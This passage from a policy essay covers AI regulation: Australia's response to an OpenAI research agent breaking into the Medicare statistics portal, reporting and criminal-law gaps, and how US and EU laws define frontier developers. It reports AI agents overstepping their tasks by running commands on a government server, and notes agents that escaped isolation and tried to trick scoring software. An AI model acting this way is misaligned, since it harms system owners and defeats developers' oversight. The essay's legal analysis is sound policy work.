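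A defender of the government could fairly answer that it may have to act in an emergency before rules can be written, and that a published list of dangerous capabilities might help attackers. A fire officer, similarly, has to be able to clear a building at once, but the building's owner can also read the fire code. Most of a standard for AI developers, such as how much testing to do and how quickly to fix a reported flaw, could likewise be published without helping attackers much.

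Mayer Brown points out that Commerce could use its existing powers to publish a control with technical thresholds, so developers would at least know which models worry the government. Anthropic wants Congress to go further. It supports letting the government block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Some states already have laws for frontier developers, but those laws do not limit what Commerce can do. The terms on which Anthropic got its models back allow Lutnick to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change.

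## Australia's test of general law against an overseas developer

The US government could make Anthropic withdraw two models within hours because Anthropic is an American company. Most governments have no frontier developer of their own, so their rules have to reach companies based abroad. Australia's rules faced that test in 2026, when an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a government website six months after the government had decided to rely on existing, technology-neutral law.

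### Two changes of policy

Australia had earlier seemed to be heading towards an AI law. In November 2024, a Senate committee recommended dedicated legislation on high-risk uses of AI across the economy, modelled on the proposed mandatory guardrails. The committee wanted the list of high-risk uses to explicitly include general-purpose models, such as large language models (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024).

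The Australian Government's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the mandatory guardrails. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the government relies instead on "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks". Each regulator deals with AI in its own field and tells the new AI Safety Institute about any gaps it finds in the law. The government says it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary.

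In a speech on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course again. He promised a new Office of AI in his own department and national AI standards backed by legislation, which the government expected to bring to Parliament in early 2027. The law firm Baker McKenzie called the speech a significant shift. Its summary covers data centres' energy and water use, copyright and national security, but mentions no safety regulator for developers.

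By then OpenAI's agent had already broken into the website, but the government did not know. The incident therefore cannot explain why Australia stopped relying mainly on existing law, though it helps explain why the government's later plans focused on frontier developers.

### What the agent did

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs it, publishes figures through an online portal called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the break-in from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament on 23 November.

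OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on its public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body. Then, on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), it turned to the Medicare portal.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information, deleted anything or kept a way back in. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the information the model reached was aggregated and later became public, according to EconoTimes'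 *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

This agent had an ordinary research task, the kind a bank or a university might give it, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later had been assigned to hack something. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so no vendor, host or deployer could share the blame.

### The delay in reporting

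The tabled documents make it possible to work out how long each stage took.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
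| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It waited about four weeks, then wrote to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. On 5 September, while Australia still didn't know about the break-in, OpenAI publicly promised a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) links that promise to an earlier, unreported escape, which had led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany.

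OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026) and said it should have handled its response better. It referred to "websites" in the plural, so the Medicare portal was not the only government site its models had entered without authorisation.

A legal deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovering the break-in, Australia would have known by the middle of August. But the 72 hours would not have started until OpenAI noticed the break-in, which may have taken almost eight weeks. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents while the agents are running.

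A reporting duty on its own could discourage monitoring, because a company that must report whatever it discovers, and may face a penalty for it, has a reason not to look. Australia found out only because OpenAI had gone back through old records and then told Services Australia what it found.

### Did any existing law require a report?

Australia has several general laws on reporting cyber incidents, but none of the main ones seems to have required OpenAI to report this one:

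- Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must report a breach of personal information that it holds if the breach is likely to cause serious harm. Services Australia held the data here, and the agent apparently saw no personal information.
- Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, operators of assets such as power grids and hospitals must report serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and less serious ones within 72. The duty covers attacks on an operator's own assets.
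- Under the Cyber Security Act 2024, businesses above a certain size must report any ransom they pay to hackers. Nobody asked for a ransom.

None of these laws mentions AI, but all were written on the assumption that the victim would report the intrusion. That made sense when intruders were nearly always criminals, who were unlikely to report themselves. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a company that discovers its own software has broken into someone else's computer.

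The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, conducted by several agencies and led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider compulsory AI safety reporting with a time limit, which suggests that OpenAI was not already under such a duty.

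### Did OpenAI commit a crime?

Australia's federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, meaning data protected by access controls. A person "causes" access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, so starting an agent that then breaks in might be enough. But prosecutors must also prove that the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any of its staff knew what the agent was doing in June.

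Unlike American law, the Code lets prosecutors attribute a guilty state of mind to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or which failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law. A prosecutor could argue that this covers a company that runs AI agents without safeguards and does not check on them for weeks. The argument is untested for AI, and its weakness is that the Code first requires an employee, agent or officer of the company to have carried out the forbidden act. An AI agent is none of these, because the law uses "agent" to mean a person who acts for another.

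Even a conviction would cost OpenAI little. The maximum penalty for an individual is two years in prison, which converts to a maximum fine of about A$198,000 for a company.

At a press conference on 10 November, a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that he did not answer directly. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". He was comparing an AI agent to a gun, and a person who handles a gun carelessly can be guilty of a crime without meaning to shoot anyone.

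### A "failure to prevent" offence

The review recommended that the government consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation. It also recommended considering a new criminal offence for companies that develop an AI model which "engages in harmful conduct" and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

Australia already has an offence of this type. Since September 2024, a company has been guilty of a crime if an employee, contractor or other associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, even if its managers didn't know. The company has a defence if it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The maximum fine is at least A$33 million and can be higher for a large company. Britain has had a similar bribery offence since 2011.

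The bribery model solves the problem of the guilty mind, but it depends on somebody else having committed bribery, which the law defines precisely. An AI agent cannot commit a crime, so Parliament would have to define "harmful conduct" by a model. If the definition covered anything that would be a crime if a human knowingly did it, the Medicare break-in would probably qualify. A broader definition could include bad medical advice, and the offence would then overlap with product liability.

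The wording also refers to the company that develops the model, so it would not cover a hospital that gives an agent too much access to its records, or a business that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and deploys it. A neutral version could punish any company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop an automated system under its control from breaking into other people's computers. That version would cover OpenAI in this case, since it was running the agent itself, but not a developer whose customer controlled the system.

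### How a national law reaches a foreign developer

A country can connect its law to a company abroad through the effects of the company's conduct, its sales, or something it owns or builds in the country.

Australian law reaches overseas developers most broadly through the effects of their conduct. Australia's computer offences apply to conduct that takes place entirely overseas if its result occurs in Australia, and the Medicare server was an Australian government system. The law therefore covers even a foreign developer that has never had an office or customer in Australia. The attorney-general must approve the prosecution if the conduct took place wholly abroad and the accused is not Australian. In practice, a developer with no presence in Australia could ignore the case.

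A government has a stronger legal basis for acting against an overseas developer if the developer sells to its residents. In 2014, Australia's consumer regulator sued Valve, the American company behind the Steam games store, for misleading customers about refunds. Valve had no office in Australia, and its contracts specified Washington State law. The courts held that Australian consumer law applied anyway, because Valve did business with about two million Australian accounts and had servers in the country. Valve had to pay A$3 million. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Australians, so the same law covers it, with maximum penalties that now start at A$50 million. But the law would only help if OpenAI had misled its customers, for example about how safely it tests its models, so it would not cover a break-in at a government portal.

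Australian courts will not always make orders that apply overseas. In 2024, the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, wanted the social network X to remove a video of a Sydney church stabbing for all users, but X had blocked it only for users in Australia. A federal judge declined to extend a temporary order for worldwide removal, partly because the order would have controlled what people in other countries could see. An order governing how OpenAI runs its experiments in California might meet a similar objection, although OpenAI could not say that the experiments' effects stayed outside Australia.

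Australia would also have difficulty collecting a fine from OpenAI. American courts often enforce foreign judgments that compensate a victim, but generally not foreign fines. Australia would therefore need OpenAI to have property or other interests within its jurisdiction. OpenAI does have interests there, including a preliminary agreement it signed in December 2025 with NextDC, an Australian data-centre company, for a computing campus in Sydney that could cost about A$7 billion.

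PM&C's review recommends encouraging frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage". By late September, politicians were already scrutinising data centre approvals more closely, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

### Early access as a condition of training in Australia

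Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which has members from both main parties, recommended using this leverage in a letter to Albanese on 12 October. It proposed that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee also wanted independent experts to work inside leading AI companies and report incidents and safety findings.

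A condition like this avoids the problem of collecting fines, because the government can withhold permission until the company complies. Unlike a prosecution, it also takes effect before a model's release. In that respect it resembles the early access that American developers give their own government, but it would be compulsory for any company that wanted to train in Australia.

But a developer can avoid the condition by training elsewhere and selling to Australians over the internet. The condition would have covered the agent that entered the Medicare portal only if OpenAI had trained it in Australia. Bargaining power also shifts as a company invests. Before it builds, strict terms may lead it to choose another country. Once it has spent billions on a campus, it cannot easily leave, but the government may be reluctant to put the jobs and investment at risk.

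Australia could instead impose duties on developers that sell there, a market few would want to give up. If the duty applied to each model on sale, it would have missed the Medicare agent, which was internal. Applying it to the whole company because it sells in Australia could also cover the company's unreleased models.

### The incident and the four conditions of reach

Existing Australian law met some of the conditions of reach, but no single law met them all.

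| Law | Does it cover OpenAI? | Did the break-in trigger it? | Does it act before harm? | Can Australia enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crime | Yes, because of the effects in Australia | Probably not, unless someone at OpenAI knew | No | With difficulty, and for a small fine |
| Incident reporting | Only for its own data or assets | No | No | There was no duty to enforce |
| Consumer protection | Yes, because it sells to Australians | Only if it misled customers | Sometimes, through court orders | Yes, as with Valve |
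| Negligence | Possibly | Only if Services Australia suffered a loss that the law compensates | No | Probably, because American courts often enforce compensation |

Most of the failures are in the trigger and timing columns, whereas Ofcom's problem with the Grok service was coverage. Australia's hacking law covers OpenAI, but it was written for break-ins that a person intends to commit.

### What the government has proposed

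On 10 November 2026, the government published the review's 18 recommendations and said it accepted all of them. It withheld the rest of the review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. PM&C later released the review itself.

The same day, ministers announced plans for an AI safety regulator. It could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that breach compulsory safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute, or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The announcement went further than the review, which had recommended only that the government "consider" a compulsory reporting scheme. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had already told the parliamentary committee that the company would support one.

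The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to test the models and investigate incidents. The question is fair, because the institute was still recruiting in March.

The Joint Select Committee published its final report later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee supported building data centres and training frontier models in Australia, but wanted conditions on the companies that do so and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. It also asked for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and noted the plan for a regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

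None of these proposals is law, so OpenAI is still subject to the same Australian laws as it was in June. As of 20 November, the government had not settled the size of the penalties or a timetable for the regulator, and it planned more consultation before drafting a bill. The criminal offences are only options that officials are considering.

### The digital duty of care

The government also plans a broader duty that would not be limited to frontier developers. In late 2024 it promised a "digital duty of care", which would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. According to Baker McKenzie, in July 2026 the government listed the duty among its AI consumer safety priorities and said it would put the onus on AI companies to build in safety from the start.

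In principle, a duty of care deals with the timing problem. A company has to assess and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, and a regulator can act if it doesn't. It could suit a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself, provided that Parliament defines the services broadly enough to avoid the gap that Britain discovered in its Online Safety Act. (The eSafety Commissioner already has enforceable rules for some platforms that distribute models.)

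The duty to protect users would have done little about the Medicare break-in, because Services Australia was not using an OpenAI service and the agent was not providing one to the public. Such a duty leaves out strangers whose computers an agent attacks, unless Parliament expressly includes them. The two plans therefore overlap less than they might seem to, since one mainly concerns products that people use, while the other would also cover what developers do inside their own companies.

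### Did neutral law fail?

Those who think the incident exposed a gap in general law can point out that a foreign company's software broke into a government system, that the news took 83 days to arrive, and that there was no obvious offence to charge. Most experts in the Stress Test survey had already judged Australia's measures against unauthorised agent actions inadequate. The incident also supports the complaint that nobody was responsible for general-purpose AI. PM&C found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

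The other reading is that Australia is planning a new regime in response to very little harm. The agent took no personal data, and Albanese called the direct implications "minor". A human hacker could presumably have used the same flaw, so part of the remedy is better security on government websites, which the review also recommends. OpenAI disclosed the break-in, apologised and cooperated, although no AI law required it to. The National AI Plan had always allowed for new rules if a gap appeared. On this view, neutral law did not fail, and Parliament can now fix the specific problem that arose under it.

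OpenAI's precautions did little to limit the damage, so the small amount of damage is a weak argument against acting. The agent lacked the usual safeguards, and OpenAI did not find out what it had done until weeks later. The same agent might have done much more harm in a system full of patient records. PM&C expects more incidents and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed comparable ones in other countries.

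But the incident supports some of the proposals better than others. It makes a good case for a reporting duty, which Parliament could write in neutral terms. Anyone who learns that a system under their control has entered another person's computer without permission would have to tell the owner within 72 hours. That rule would apply equally to a bank's faulty software and a security firm's misdirected test. Parliament could write the new offence neutrally too.

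Independent checks of models are harder to justify from this case alone, because a check just before release would have come too late. The agent broke in during internal training and evaluation. To prevent such a break-in, a regulator would have to supervise how developers contain and monitor their agents during development. The government's plan includes monitoring security controls at that stage. It is hard to see how a neutral law could require such supervision without first identifying which companies do work dangerous enough to need it.

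## Whether a law can single out frontier developers and stay neutral

A law that supervises how developers build and test their models first has to identify which developers it covers. Legislatures can do this by the computing power used in training, what a model can do, how many people use it, or the company's size or spending. Any of these criteria treats some AI companies differently from others, which departs from neutrality in the sense of equal treatment. Meyers and colleagues accept that departure if the criterion is a reasonable proxy for risk. The four criteria differ greatly in how well they track risk and how long they are likely to keep tracking it.

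### The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its definitions, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, build on one another:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros). The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.
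- A frontier developer has trained a frontier model, or has started to.
- A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments for each new frontier model. It must also send the emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

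A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

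New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 of July 2026 use the same compute and revenue thresholds. New York's definition originally covered models distilled from larger ones, but the state adopted California's wording in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Both states require large developers to register. From January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

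Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through simulated attacks, and must assess and mitigate the risks. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models and their infrastructure secure.

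| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25, open to rebuttal |
| Revenue line for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Compulsory yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
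| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

An earlier version of California's bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million, according to a legislative committee's analysis. The current maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

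### Training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before it starts, using a standard approximation:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used.

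Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

That is more than seven times the EU threshold but 28% below the American one. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California law does not count it as a frontier model. The developer could train it on up to about 55 trillion tokens without crossing the American threshold. Reinforcement learning would also count, but it would have to make up 28% of total training compute to bring the model up to that threshold. Industry observers estimated that all training after the first stage made up 10 to 20% of the total in 2025, though they expected that share to rise (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*).

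Models of this size can be at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. In a discussion on the LessWrong forum, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and another pointed out that since Kaplan wrote only "most", the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

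If even one Claude model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs, SB 53 covers Anthropic as a company. But the law requires reports before release and after incidents only for frontier models, so it encourages Anthropic to report an incident involving a smaller Claude model without requiring it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

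David Sacks objects to the lower compute threshold. He wrote in October that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. He has a point that the bill would cover more companies over time, because computing gets cheaper every year. But a revenue condition like California's would spare most start-ups, and a legislature could raise the threshold later.

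A compute threshold is neutral between companies and model designs, and a developer knows early whether it will cross it. But compute is an input, so it indicates a model's capability only while developers use it with similar efficiency. The Biden administration set the threshold at 10^26 operations in 2023, when no model on the market had used that much. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If efficient developers keep building leading models with less compute, the threshold will cover many ordinary models and still miss some of the strongest.

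The count is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computation that produced artificial training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. The Commission's guidelines generally count artificial data, while SB 53 does not mention it. A developer could also train a huge model and distil it into a small one that keeps much of its ability. Developers usually keep their figures secret, and outsiders have few ways to check them, although a compute provider may be able to estimate a large customer's use.

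The AI Act lets the Commission change an outdated numerical threshold through a delegated act. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Capability

A line based on what a model can do is the most neutral of the four, because it would apply however the developer built the model, but it is also the hardest to draw. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units that represent the same difference anywhere on the scale, as degrees on a thermometer do, so nobody can reliably say how much better one model is than another. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which helps researchers compare models but would leave lawyers much to dispute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,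 Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The EU compares each model with the best ones available instead of using a fixed scale. Its definition therefore keeps up with progress automatically, which is an advantage over a number in a statute. But a model's danger does not depend on how it ranks against other models. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, when it no longer matches the most advanced models.

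An absolute test would fix this. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 uses one for cyber operations, but the tests are classified, so a developer cannot be sure in advance whether its model will qualify. Publishing the tests would let developers train a model to score just below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two further problems. Dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. And a company that faces regulation if it finds such abilities has a reason not to look for them, as with reporting duties. A law could weaken that incentive by making the tests compulsory, but it would then need another criterion for deciding who has to run them.

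In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, a measure somewhere between compute and capability that shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that developers agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but noted that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. A developer could therefore keep its loss above an agreed limit and still make the model much more capable.

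### Number of users

A threshold based on user numbers is neutral and already familiar in law. The EU's Digital Services Act gives extra duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever technology they run on. The AI Act uses user numbers as a secondary criterion. When the Commission considers designating a model, it presumes the model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

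A threshold based on the number of users suits harms that grow with exposure. If a chatbot encourages one vulnerable teenager in a million to harm themselves, the number of teenagers using it matters more than the compute used to train it. A popular companion app built on a weak model might warrant strict rules about children, but rules on biological weapons would make little sense for it.

User numbers are a poor guide to the most serious frontier risks. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal had no users outside OpenAI. Developers may also limit early access to a powerful model to a few dozen organisations.

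Users are also hard to count. A developer's only customer may be a software vendor whose triage assistant serves 200 hospitals. People can download an open-weight model without registering with anyone. A company near a threshold could try to stay under it by selling through resellers or letting people use its product without an account, and the law would need rules for both.

### Size or spending of the company

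Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the best-known proposal for regulating the company as a whole in their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration and leave open how strict the duties should be.

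They compare this to financial regulation. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank mismanages itself. They think AI developers are more like banks, and give examples of risks that a rule about individual models would miss:

- A developer guards a valuable training method badly, and a hostile government steals it.
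- An employee sabotages the systems that are supposed to detect dangerous behaviour.
- Hundreds of small models work together, and none of them is large enough to count on its own.
- A company uses a model internally, for example to trade on financial markets.

The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare break-in both happened during internal use. A duty on the whole company would have applied to both incidents, whichever models the agents ran on.

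Spending is easy to measure, because accountants already audit it and tax authorities check how much companies spend on research. But the proposal is less neutral than it looks, because it still defines the technology that the money must be spent on. The $1 billion has to go towards developing models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures". A carmaker that spends $1 billion on self-driving software would probably fall outside that wording, but the answer would be less clear if it also wanted the software to hold conversations and plan journeys.

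A law's reach also depends on whether it counts spending or revenue. Safe Superintelligence, an American AI company, had raised about $3 billion within a year of its founding in 2024 without selling a product. A company like that could train a model far above 10^26 operations without becoming a "large" developer under SB 53, because it has no revenue. A spending threshold would cover it.

**Small firms with strong models.** In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and coding tests. R1's base model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that first stage of training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek said the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. The company's total spending was certainly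 higher, but a rival that copied its published methods might have spent far less than $1 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this weakness. They think that if dangerous abilities spread to many small firms, a rule for large companies will still be necessary but no longer sufficient. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else, though they recommend making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

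**Open-weight developers.** A rule with a spending threshold covers a large company that publishes its models, and can require it to assess the risks first. After publication, the rule covers very little, because someone who removes a model's safeguards may spend only a few hundred dollars and fall below the threshold. The sample definition also counts only spending in the previous and current years, so a developer that cut its spending could stop being covered while people were still downloading its models.

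**Corporate restructuring.** A company could divide its research among several subsidiaries, each spending $900 million. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point to rules in banking, labour and bankruptcy law that treat related companies as one. They expect evasion to be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier. SB 53 adds together the revenue of companies under common control. Illinois goes further by defining a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", which could cover two independent companies that train a model jointly. Restructuring is therefore the easiest of these difficulties to solve.

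A legislature could also combine the lines, so that training a single model above a compute line brings all of a developer's risky activities under regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest this as an intermediate step. The developer would then have to report an incident even if the model involved was below the line. SB 53 partly does this, since the framework it requires must cover internal use, but it still ties most duties to individual frontier models.

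### Which incidents developers have to report

Drawing the line well settles only who is covered. The Medicare break-in would probably not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53, even if the agent was running on a frontier model. The term covers four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, or changes or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result;
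- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which kills or injures someone;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt in the Medicare incident, and OpenAI has not said the agent deceived it. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to the fourth event, because the agents evaded the isolation OpenAI had set up and tried to trick its scoring software. OpenAI could still dispute whether this raised the risk of a catastrophe.

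A report might not have helped Australia either. Reports go to California's emergency office and are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 does not mention sharing them with the foreign government whose website the agent entered.

The AI Act's reporting duty turns on one definition, as the Institute for Law & AI has pointed out. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

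- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition requires actual harm, so a near miss does not count. If OpenAI's agent had entered a health-statistics portal in Paris, read some program files and left, the company could have argued that it had nothing to report. The definition also refers to an AI system, although the duty to report falls on the provider of a model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could also argue that it need not report an incident during internal testing.

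The EU's code of practice for these models closes part of the gap. Developers that sign it promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, generally within five days. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it when it came out in 2025.

AI-specific laws don't have to be written this way. A legislature could add unauthorised access to another person's computer to either list. A technology-neutral duty to tell the computer's owner about the access would serve the same purpose without defining a frontier model.

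### Must a developer's safety practices be adequate?

Critics make the more basic complaint that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough. This is largely correct for the American laws. SB 53 requires a framework that describes how the developer approaches ten subjects, including testing, security and internal use, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer whose framework promises one afternoon of testing for knowledge of biological weapons would comply by doing that testing and publishing an honest summary.

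Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as its sponsor's step back from mandates about how developers operate, after the governor vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. The law firm ZwillGen lists the requirements he dropped, including safety procedures before training, yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state then replaced it with California's approach.

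Illinois brought back the audit, and from 2028 an independent auditor will check whether a large developer has substantially complied with the Act and will assess its internal controls. The audit should catch a company that ignores its own framework, but it is a weaker check on a company that follows a poor framework, because the Act sets no standard for acceptable risk.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that nobody yet knows what an adequate framework contains, and that a fixed standard might lock in the wrong tests. Published frameworks let researchers compare companies and give prosecutors something to enforce, since SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But this also gives companies an incentive to write vaguely, as deception law does.

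The complaint applies less to the EU. The AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks and to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", so the Commission can object to weak precautions as well as broken promises. But the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and the code of practice lets each developer set its own criteria.

Under negligence law, courts judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, but usually only after harm has occurred. SB 1047 would have imposed a statutory duty of reasonable care on developers of the largest models and required them to submit safety plans. Courts would still have decided case by case how much care was reasonable.

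## Platforms that distribute models

The frontier AI laws in the United States and the EU put their main duties on developers. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, most people download them from a third party, usually an open repository such as Hugging Face. Australia has had binding rules for these repositories since December 2024, and it made them without passing an AI law.

### A general Act filled in by a specific standard

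Among the broad categories of internet service in Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 is the "designated internet service", a catch-all for services that let people in Australia access material over the internet, apart from social media, messaging and on-demand services. The definition of "material", which the law firm Dundas Lawyers reproduces, includes data. A model's weights are data, so the category covers a website that lets people in Australia download them.

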